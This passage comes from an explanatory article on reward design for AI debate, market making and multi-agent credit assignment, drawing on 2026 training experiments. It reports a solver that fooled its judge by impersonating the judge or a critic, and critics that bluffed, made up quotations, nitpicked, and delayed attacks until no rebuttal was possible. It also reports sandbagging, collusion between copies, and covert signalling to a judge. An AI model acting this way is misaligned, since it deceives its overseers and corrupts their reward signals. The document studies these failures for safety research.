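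1/(4d), where d = 150K, rounded up.

K measures how much small errors in the steps can affect the final result. When K = 1, the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

The reward is still all or nothing, but the size of the error determines who gets it. An error of 0.1 percentage points doesn't count against Alice, but an error of 0.3 loses her the debate. If Bob objects to the smaller error, he loses, so he has no reason to raise trivial objections. However, this precision requires many samples. With K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million by the formula (assuming its logarithm is natural), and halving the threshold would quadruple that number.

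The tolerance also gives Alice some freedom, and Holland and colleagues study how she might use it. In their mathematical model, she only has to win, and small biases in her probabilities don't change the verdict. She can therefore slant them to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. The amount of information grows with the square of the bias and in proportion to the number of rounds. Halving the bias cuts the information per round to a quarter, but four times as many rounds restore the total. They propose looking for consistent deviations over several rounds, because errors too small to count individually can add up, though the extra checks mean more work for the judge.

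Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, was designed for arguments whose errors are hard to find. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain that it works for problems that can be broken down stably enough that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. They say the models still train to win as often as possible, and the protocol doesn't reward them in proportion to the size of an error. The protocol's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the models may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them.

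Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of problems that works on every individual question. They illustrate it with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misreported. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a 25 per cent chance of finding a false one:

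(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice claims a support rate of 60 per cent, the chance falls to 17 per cent, and at 51 per cent it is about 2 per cent. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single false report could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice therefore loses immediately if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

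The limit on sensitivity is a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If each paper leads to a further argument of the same kind, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where d is now the number of levels. With three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Checking every branch would mean examining 99³ claims, or about 970,000.

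In this protocol, the reward doesn't depend on the size of an individual error, but the evidence must favour a claim by a minimum margin. Alice can't win by claiming that the evidence favours her by one paper, even if the claim is true, so she must find a sturdier argument or give up the question. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgements on the same argument if it can only ask for those judgements and not inspect how people reach them.

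### Paying for how far the judge's view moves

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a reward that depends directly on how much an argument changes a model's estimate. One model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, gives an argument that should change this estimate as much as possible. The predictor then makes a new estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing. The person then reads the arguments and gives a final probability, p*. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

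If the estimate at step t is pₜ, the adversary's reward for that step is

|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

The predictor's loss is −p* ln pₜ − (1 − p*) ln(1 − pₜ), which is smallest on average when its prediction, pₜ, correctly anticipates the person's final view, p*. The adversary is rewarded for surprising the predictor, so it should get no reward once the predictor has accounted for every argument.

Under this rule, a small shift should earn little. A two-step example confirms this but also reveals a loophole:

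| Arguments | Estimate | Adversary's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A strong one, then a weak one on the same side | 50% → 80% → 81% | 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 |
| One for and one against, given together | 50% → 55% | 0.05 |
| The same two, given separately | 50% → 80% → 55% | 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 |

The weak argument receives one thirtieth of the strong argument's reward and does not reduce the earlier reward. A win-or-lose rule could have given the whole reward to whichever argument came last.

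The loophole exists because the absolute value gives a positive reward for both a move up and a move back down, whereas the two cancel out under the per-step rule for improvements. The adversary therefore earns eleven times as much by giving the two arguments separately. Ten facts that each move the estimate by 5 points, six for and four against, would earn 0.10 if given together and 0.50 if given one at a time.

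An earlier idea had a similar problem. The researcher Katja Grace had proposed buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Hubinger reports that Christiano eventually rejected the scheme because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into arbitrarily small pieces to earn more.

Hubinger's remedy is to make the adversary short-sighted, so that it maximises only the reward for the current step. It should then present all the arguments that push in one direction together. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, also describes short-sighted trading as one of the method's main intended advantages. Hubinger argues that checking whether a model plans beyond its next step may be easier than checking whether it plans beyond the end of a debate.

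Making the adversary short-sighted doesn't fully close the loophole in the table. On the first step, the argument for yes earns 0.30 by itself but only 0.05 together with the argument against, so even a short-sighted adversary gives only the argument for yes. A good predictor would account for the counterargument in advance and stay near 55 per cent. But the adversary then has a reason to vary its arguments unpredictably, and the estimates may never settle.

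The reward also doesn't depend on whether a change brings the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose the right answer is yes and the estimate is 80 per cent. A misleading argument that lowers it to 30 per cent earns 0.50, and a rebuttal that restores it earns another 0.50. In Hanson's market, a forecaster who made the misleading change would lose money when the answer became known, but in Hubinger's proposal nobody checks the answer, and the training target is the person's final opinion. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

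Some small shifts also earn less reward than their importance warrants. An argument that moves the estimate from 49 to 51 per cent can reverse a decision but earns only 0.02. One that moves it from 98 to 99 per cent halves the estimated chance that the answer is no, but earns only 0.01.

For open-ended questions, the predictor estimates how likely the person is to give each possible answer. The adversary's reward then depends on how the designer measures a change in these estimates. If the measure treats two wordings of one answer as different answers, the adversary can earn a large reward by persuading the person to prefer a slightly edited version. Undercutting would then return, even though the scheme bases the reward on the size of the change. A measure based on meaning would reduce this reward, but it needs a reliable way to tell how similar two answers are.

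A commenter on the proposal also doubted that market making could handle questions as hard as those debate can. In debate, the judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, while in market making the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Suppose each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can settle the sum of 1,024 numbers in about ten rounds by repeatedly halving the list and disputing one of the halves. In market making, a person who can't trust claims about half the list would need roughly a thousand arguments.

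### Using a small edge to reveal hidden ability

A large reward for a small advantage is useful when models hold back on purpose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study how to reward AI agents when the designer knows neither what they want nor what they can do. One of their examples is sandbagging, in which an agent pretends to be less capable than it is. Another example ties the agents' rewards together so that they compete.

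A simple example shows how coupling can help. Suppose the designer knows that two agents can produce answers of quality 7, but both can actually reach 10. Each agent values hiding its extra ability at 1.2 per unit of quality. If the designer rewards each agent with 1 per unit, both stay at 7, because each further unit would earn them 1 and lose them 1.2.

Now suppose the better answer wins a prize of 10, split on a tie. At 7 each, both agents expect 5. An agent that moves to 7.1 gives up secrecy worth 0.12 and gains 5. The other agent then has the same reason to move to 7.2, and neither will stay below 10. At 10 each, they still receive 5, and an agent that went back to 7 would lose that 5 and regain secrecy worth only 3.6. The agents reveal their hidden ability because a slightly better answer gains them much more than the secrecy they give up.

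This works only if the agents don't cooperate. Two copies of one model might both stay at 7 and share the prize, which would leave them better off than competing. Irving and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping debate zero-sum. If both models were rewarded for appearing honest, they could support each other's lies.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. That is plausible when agents work separately, because an agent that can't produce an answer of quality 10 can't submit one. But if it can see a rival's answer of that quality, it can copy the answer, improve it by 0.1 and appear more capable than the rival. A designer who uses competition to measure ability therefore needs to prevent agents from seeing each other's answers before they submit their own.

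## Experiments that train AI critics to win debates

Most early tests of debate used people, or language models not trained to debate. In 2024 OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to help people find bugs in code written by language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that model-written critiques help reviewers find flaws, but critics also report problems that don't exist. In debate training, a false report that convinces the judge changes the rewards of both models. Several experiments from 2026 show how critics behave when their reward depends on convincing a judge.

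### Google DeepMind's solver and critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a single model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic argues against that solution. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and decides whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the fraction of eight such verdicts that go in its favor, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction.

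The researchers chose a weaker judge and never updated it, to imitate a supervisor overseeing a more capable system. The judge could solve about 66 per cent of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The experiments compared debate with two other sources of reward: the same judge without a critic, and the answer key. In the runs with a judge, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

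| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45.

The gain of two percentage points is modest, and it comes from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with the answer key. The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more, because on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when it starts and so don't know when to stop training.

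Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. One wrong solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic called Bob took part. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

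After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the critique. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may argue dishonestly, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

### Real flaws, nitpicks and bluffs

The critic often won by pointing out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified. It also learned to nitpick the wording of problems, as described earlier.

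Two of the published debates show, respectively, a sound objection and a bluff. In the first, the solver had to minimise an expression and assumed that a quantity could reach its lower limit. The critic objected that it could not, and the judge agreed after checking the algebra. In the second, the solver correctly answered a question about a geometric sequence and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. The critic called this check contradictory, but the judge worked through the solution again and rejected the objection.

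The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. In another version, the instructions were to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Training led to the same adversarial behaviour under both, because the critic was rewarded for votes against the solver and would lose those votes by confirming a solution.

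The reward also overrode an instruction telling the solver to give wrong answers. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was an easier way to win. But training did not correct a critic that they had told to mislead a weakened judge. It kept inventing errors, which the judge continued to believe.

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues responded by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique exceeded the limit. All three limits kept the solver's accuracy stable. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the debate. A short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

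The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy with the weakened judge close to what it was with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

The critic's bluffs don't show that the model couldn't recognise correct solutions. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to reward the model for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

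### Why two votes out of eight are worth winning

Suppose the solver's answer is correct. A critic that confirms it wins no votes and earns 0, while one that quibbles about the wording wins two votes and earns 2/8 = 0.25, and the solver's reward falls from 1 to 0.75. If the majority decided the whole reward, the quibbling critic would earn 0 and the solver would still earn 1.

Votes vary, so a nitpick could get a majority by luck. If each of the eight votes independently has a 25 per cent chance of favouring it, at least five will do so 2.7 per cent of the time. The critic's average reward is then 0.027 under a majority rule, about a ninth of the 0.25 it would get if its reward were its share of the votes.

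A majority rule also reduces the reward for real objections that are hard to explain. An objection that wins each vote with probability 37.5 per cent earns 0.375 on average when the reward is the share of votes won, but only 0.14 under a majority rule. A critic that is still learning to explain such objections would get little reward for its early progress. Kenton and colleagues averaged the votes to make the reward smoother.

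The nitpick may not have caused both of the votes credited to it. A noisy judge might have cast one of them against the solution without reading any critique, in which case the critic's marginal contribution is one vote, or 0.125. A developer could measure this contribution by also collecting verdicts without the critique, which would double the judge's work.

Nitpicks don't necessarily harm the solver's training. Suppose they reduce the average reward for correct answers from 1 to 0.75, while real objections reduce the reward for wrong answers from 1 to 0.40. Training still favours correct answers. It would stop doing so only if objections reduced the reward for correct answers as much as for wrong ones.

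### How the training algorithm can enlarge a small edge

A nitpick that wins a few votes earns only a small reward, but GRPO in its common form can enlarge small differences in reward, as explained earlier. It converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages that answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the same correct solution. Three confirm it and win no votes, and the fourth is a nitpick.

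| Votes won by the nitpick | Its reward | Advantage with the division | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.19 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |

With the division, a single stray vote encourages the nitpick as strongly as a unanimous verdict. If only one critique in a group of G wins any votes, its advantage is √(G − 1), however many votes it wins. Larger groups make the problem worse because this advantage grows with G, reaching 2.65 when G is 8.

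The nitpick does worse when the solution contains a real error and another critique points it out. If the four critiques get 0, 0, 2 and 8 votes, the nitpick with two votes has an advantage of −0.15, and the critique that identified the error has an advantage of 1.68. The division therefore encourages nitpicking mainly on correct solutions, where there is no real error to report.

Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division by the standard deviation and use only rᵢ − mean(r). A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Under both, a nitpick that wins two votes is reinforced a quarter as strongly as it would be if it won all eight. The drawback is that problems with small differences in reward have little influence on training, even when those differences are real.

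Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, so it is unknown whether this effect contributed to the nitpicking they observed. A majority rule would prevent the effect in the two-vote case, because all four critiques would earn 0, leaving no difference for the algorithm to enlarge.

### A critic that attacked every solution

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did more harm. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained as both solver and critic on an easier set of mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

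In a longer version of the debate, the solver could rebut the critic, who then made a final statement. The critic learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and to attack it only in the final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver still became more accurate. This can happen if correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones, even when the judge rejects most of both. The experimenters subtracted the group's average reward but did not apply GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so critics can learn spurious attacks even without that scaling.

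Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems partly explain the difference between the two experiments. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so the experimenters had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind model still had to learn both how to solve the problems and how to find errors.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training without changing any model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual reasoning, and then wrote 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read one critique of a solution and then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

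The group then used best-of-n selection, which draws n entries from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score. For critiques, the highest-ranked entry was the one that most lowered the judge's estimate. If an entry ranks rth from the bottom of a pool of N, the chance of selecting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The formula uses an entry's rank but not its score. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top entry has an 18.3 per cent chance of being selected and the runner-up 15.2 per cent, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by 0.5. Best-of-n selection therefore turns a graded score into a ranking, as GRPO does with two answers.

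Adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques improved accuracy very little further on average, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In a follow-up comment, a researcher reported that extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's estimates were averaged over all of them. Choosing the most damaging critique made little difference, except in programming debates that included a rebuttal.

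One pair of critiques shows how a small difference between arguments can decide the outcome. The problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree, starting from its centre. The solver's formula gives 6 for a tree with two branches of length one, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end takes three more steps on average.

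One critique tried this case, miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula matched. The judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another critique also tried it, miscalculated the answer as 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The second critique deserved to win because the formula does fail in this case, but its figure was also wrong. A reward based only on the verdict does not train the critic to correct that figure.

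In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn performed no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver. The results may differ because selecting among 50 solutions tests a critic only briefly, while a solver in training has many steps to discover what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has learned to exploit an untrained one.

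### When judges check objections

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also tested debate without training. It paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the solver's answer, so it did not have to attack correct answers. For comparison, the solver argued for its answer without a critic.

The study scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying incorrect ones. It also reviewed samples of transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

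| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
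| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes in score are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it.

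Most of the benefit came from judges accepting wrong answers less often, with the rate falling by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairs. Rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

These results are a reason to reward objections that a judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails. A developer could also run the program on that input, so that a critic gets no reward for inventing a failure. A vague complaint that a proof lacks rigour can't be tested this way. But the study covers only five pairs of models, and none of its critics had been trained to win. A judge that relies on an honest critic may do worse once the critic has learned to bluff through training.

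### Copying a rival remains untested

Researchers have observed nitpicking in trained critics but not undercutting, because the critics in these experiments could only comment on an answer. They could not copy another model's answer, improve it slightly and submit it as a rival entry.

The closest test was a preliminary DeepMind run in which the judge compared two solutions that the model had written separately. The preferred solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. The model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses faster under this rule than when the judge assessed each solution alone, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The run shows a danger of rewarding rank, but it didn't test copying because neither solution built on the other.

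Researchers could test this directly by showing one model another's finished answer and letting it submit an edited version. They could then measure whether the model that answers first gradually does less work, as the example of the pioneer and the copier predicts.

### Rewarding critics when the answer improves

Another way to discourage nitpicking is to let the solver revise its answer and reward the critic for the improvement. An objection that wins two votes but doesn't improve the answer then gets no reward. In *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in images combined with text, part of the reward depends on what a separate model does with the critic's feedback. Feedback that produces no visible improvement counts as neutral.

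An answer can improve without the critic's help. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured this on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote answers that scored 72.33 on average, then revised them with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback given to the model | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A critique written for a different answer | 0.55 |
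| Critique from an untrained 120B model | 1.49 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for improvement in the answer | 2.11 |
| Critique from a critic rewarded for improvement traced to its critique | 2.78 |

Revision without a critique already gains 0.97 points, so rewarding a critic for the whole improvement credits it with gains that would have happened without it. Subtracting the 0.97 leaves a marginal contribution of 1.14 points for the critic rewarded for improvement and 1.81 points for the critic rewarded for traced improvement.

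A judge traces an improvement by reading the original answer, the critique and the revision together. It considers whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the model followed the advice and whether that aspect of the answer improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10. A critic can therefore lose credit for good advice that the model cannot follow, which creates an incentive to fit its advice to the model's abilities.

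The advantage shrank after Kim and colleagues trained the writing model on its improved answers. The model then scored 75.96 with the critic rewarded for traced improvement and 75.63 with the critic rewarded for any improvement. Continuing to update the critic as the writing model changed raised the score to 76.72.

Their training compares four critiques of the same answer, which removes the average gain that all four revisions share. One revision may still turn out better for reasons unrelated to its critique. The training uses GRPO and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 7, 7, 7 and 8 have the same effect as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10. When a second judge model scored the same revisions, it ranked 77.9 per cent of the untied pairs in the same order as the first. Where the two judges disagreed, training may have strongly encouraged a critique whose revision the second judge considered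 worse.

Rewarding a critic for improvement also gives it no reason to report an error that nobody can fix. If a critic finds a fatal gap in a proof and the solver cannot repair it, the revision is no better, so the critic gets no reward, even though the objection should stop the developer from accepting the proof.

Other systems therefore also reward the critic for judging the original answer correctly. *RefCritic* (2025) and *Critique-RL* (2025) both combine this with a reward for effective revisions. In *Critique-RL*'s tests on mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 36.9 per cent to 44.2 per cent with a critic trained on examples, and to 49.5 per cent during a second round of reinforcement learning. Over the same two stages of training, the critic's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 66.5 to 85.0 per cent. Mathematics problems have an answer key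 that can supply the reward for correct judgements, but the open-ended tasks for which researchers proposed debate do not.

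## Shapley values and the credit due to a copier

When several agents build one answer, the per-step rule divides the credit according to the order in which their work arrived. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, instead averages each agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined.

### The formula

Let v(S) be the value of what a group S of agents can produce. If agent i joins the group, its marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of agent i is

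φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and n is the number of agents in total. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two agents can join in only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ v(A) + ½ (v(A and B) − v(B)).

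*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a game called Escape Room. One agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9, and neither gains anything alone. Each agent's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × (9 − 0) = 4.5, so the agent that leaves should give the other 5.5.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, list the four conditions, or axioms, that only the Shapley value satisfies together:

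- balance, also known as efficiency: the shares add up to the whole value;
- symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share;
- zero element: an agent that adds nothing to any group gets nothing;
- additivity: an agent's share of two tasks combined is the sum of its shares of each.

None of these conditions depends on who worked first or who copied whom. That information can affect the credit only through v, the value assigned to each group.

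### What could the copier have done alone?

Suppose A produces work worth 10, and B copies it and adds 0.1, making the final result worth 10.1. The Shapley split depends on what B's work would be worth without A's.

One option is to value B's report as written, at 10.1. Then

φ_A = ½ × 10 + ½ × (10.1 − 10.1) = 5.00,

φ_B = ½ × 10.1 + ½ × (10.1 − 10) = 5.10.

The copier gets more than the author. But if B would have produced nothing without A's work, its value alone is 0, and

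φ_A = ½ × 10 + ½ × (10.1 − 0) = 10.05,

φ_B = ½ × 0 + ½ × (10.1 − 10) = 0.05.

In general, if B alone is worth b, A receives 10.05 − b/2 and B receives 0.05 + b/2. The table also shows A's profit, assuming that A spent 6, like the pioneer in the earlier example, and that the sponsor pays 1 per unit.

| What B is worth alone | A's credit | B's credit | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 (its report as written) | 5.00 | 5.10 | −1.00 |
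| 10 (it could have matched A) | 5.05 | 5.05 | −0.95 |
| 5 (it could have done half as well) | 7.55 | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| 0 (it could have done nothing) | 10.05 | 0.05 | 4.05 |

A loses money whenever B alone is worth more than 8.1. The second row is the most troubling for AI training, because the agents in a team are often copies of one model. In that case, B could have done A's work itself but copied it instead, and the Shapley value still gives B half the credit.

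Subtracting costs improves this result because A then makes a profit. After costs, A's work is worth 10 − 6 = 4, B's own attempt would have been worth the same, and their combined work is worth 10.1 − 6.1 = 4. Each agent gets its costs back plus half of the 4, so A receives 8 and B receives 2.1. However, the sponsor has to know what each agent spent and what B would have spent working alone.

The last row also has a drawback. B receives only half of the 0.1 it added, and A gets the rest because the improvement depended on A's work. If the improvement took effort equivalent to 0.1 of reward, B would be worse off for making it. The per-step rule would have given B the full 0.1.

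The sponsor can estimate b in two ways. The first is to delete A's messages from the record and score what remains. This takes little compute, but B's report still contains everything it took from A. The second is to run B again without A's work. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the second method, which replays the record up to the first message of the removed agent and then has the remaining agents write new messages without it.

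Yang and colleagues say that an agent that duplicates another's work will earn almost nothing under this method. That is true if the copier can contribute nothing without the original. If it can do the work itself, the new run will show this, and by symmetry two equally able agents get equal credit.

Leave-one-out, which takes less computation than the Shapley value, gives each agent the final value minus the value without that agent. It fails badly on duplicates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if two sellers offer identical data, each gets zero, because the other's data can replace theirs. In the copier example, with B's report valued as written, A gets 10.1 − 10.1 = 0 and B gets 10.1 − 10 = 0.1.

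### Clones and false names

An agent can also copy its own work and submit it under several names. Agarwal and colleagues studied this in a market for training data. Two sellers with identical data each receive half the payment. If one of them lists the same data again under a second name, each of the three names receives a third, so that seller gets two thirds. With nine extra names it would get ten elevenths, or 91 per cent, although the buyer gains nothing from the copies.

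*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tested this on handwritten digits. An honest party supplied images of 0 and 8, and another party supplied images of 2 and 8 and then added as many as four replicas of its data. When the Shapley calculation valued each group of datasets by the accuracy of the model trained on it, the replicating party's combined share rose with each replica and the honest party's fell. The researchers then kept the Shapley formula but changed how they valued each group, and the honest party received as much as all the replicas combined.

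Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no division rule can both pay out the full value and make cloning unprofitable. Nothing in the three identical listings shows whether they belong to two sellers or three, so the market has to pay the same amount for each. If it pays out the full value, each listing gets a third, and a seller with two listings gets two thirds instead of half.

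Their own rule therefore pays out less than the full value. It multiplies each seller's Shapley value by

e^(−λ × total similarity to the other sellers' data),

where identical data has a similarity of 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Banzhaf value, a measure that researchers often use for voting power, also discourages cloning. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over all groups of the other agents, giving each group the same weight.

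The table compares the rules for two sellers, A and B, whose identical data is worth 100, before and after A adds one clone.

| Rule | A before | A after | B before | B after | Total paid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50 | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Shapley value with similarity penalty (λ = 1) | 18.4 | 9.0 | 18.4 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

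The similarity penalty makes cloning unprofitable, but even before A adds a clone, two honest sellers who collected the same data independently share only 37 per cent of its value. Under the Banzhaf value, A neither gains nor loses from one clone, because each of its two names adds value only in groups that lack the other, which halves the payment per name. With k clones, A's total payment is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original, so two clones would reduce it by a quarter.

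In both cases, B loses at least half its payment because of something A did. A seller that wants to drive out a rival can therefore use a single clone to halve the rival's Banzhaf payment at no cost to itself. The harm to B matters in both model training and markets, but paying out less than the full value matters less in training, since a developer doesn't need rewards to add up to a fixed sum.

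*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Shapley value doesn't resist cloning in games with diminishing returns, where an agent adds less to a larger group.

A false-name-proof rule would have to block every use of extra names, including splitting one's work among them. Suppose an answer is worthless without all three of its parts, and A wrote two of them and B wrote one. Under the Shapley value each gets half, but if A submits its two parts under separate names, it gets two thirds. The Banzhaf value prevents this, because splitting one participant into two never changes that participant's total.

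Under the Banzhaf value, however, a contributor can gain credit by splitting its work among three names. Suppose A has three pieces of work, and any two of them are enough to produce the full value of 100. A receives 100 if it submits all three under one name. If it submits each under a separate name, each piece makes the difference in half of the possible groups and earns 50, so A receives 150 in total. This example falls outside the diminishing-returns case that Han and colleagues study, because the second piece adds more than the first.

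Resisting clones also doesn't protect an author from someone else's copying. With only two agents, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, so a copier whose report the sponsor values as written still gets 5.10 and the author gets 5.00.

### Three credit rules in training

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained groups of language models under different credit rules. The agents searched software documentation in which another model had planted 20 contradictions. Each agent listed pairs of passages it judged contradictory, and the group's answer was the combined list without duplicates.

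He and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example in which three agents look for four contradictions. Each contradiction found adds 0.25 to the group's score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. The group found two contradictions and made four false claims, for a score of 0.25.

| Agent's claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings 1 and 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
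| Finding 1 and one false claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three false claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

Rewarding each agent for its own success gives both agents that reported finding 1 full credit for it. Team reward gives the agent that made only false claims as much as the others. Shapley credit splits the credit for finding 1 between the two agents that reported it and penalizes each agent for its own false claims.

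For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B for 40 steps in groups of four agents that shared the same weights. Each step used eight sets of documents, with eight attempts at each, and every agent could open every passage. They scored the groups by F1, which combines recall (the share of planted contradictions found) and precision (the share of claims that were right). If a group makes r claims, h of them true, and there are t contradictions to find, then

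F1 = 2h / (r + t).

A quarter of the Shapley reward was the team's score, and half of each agent's positive Shapley share went to any agents whose messages it had cited. The table gives results in per cent on 16 new sets of documents.

| Training reward | Recall, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
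| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
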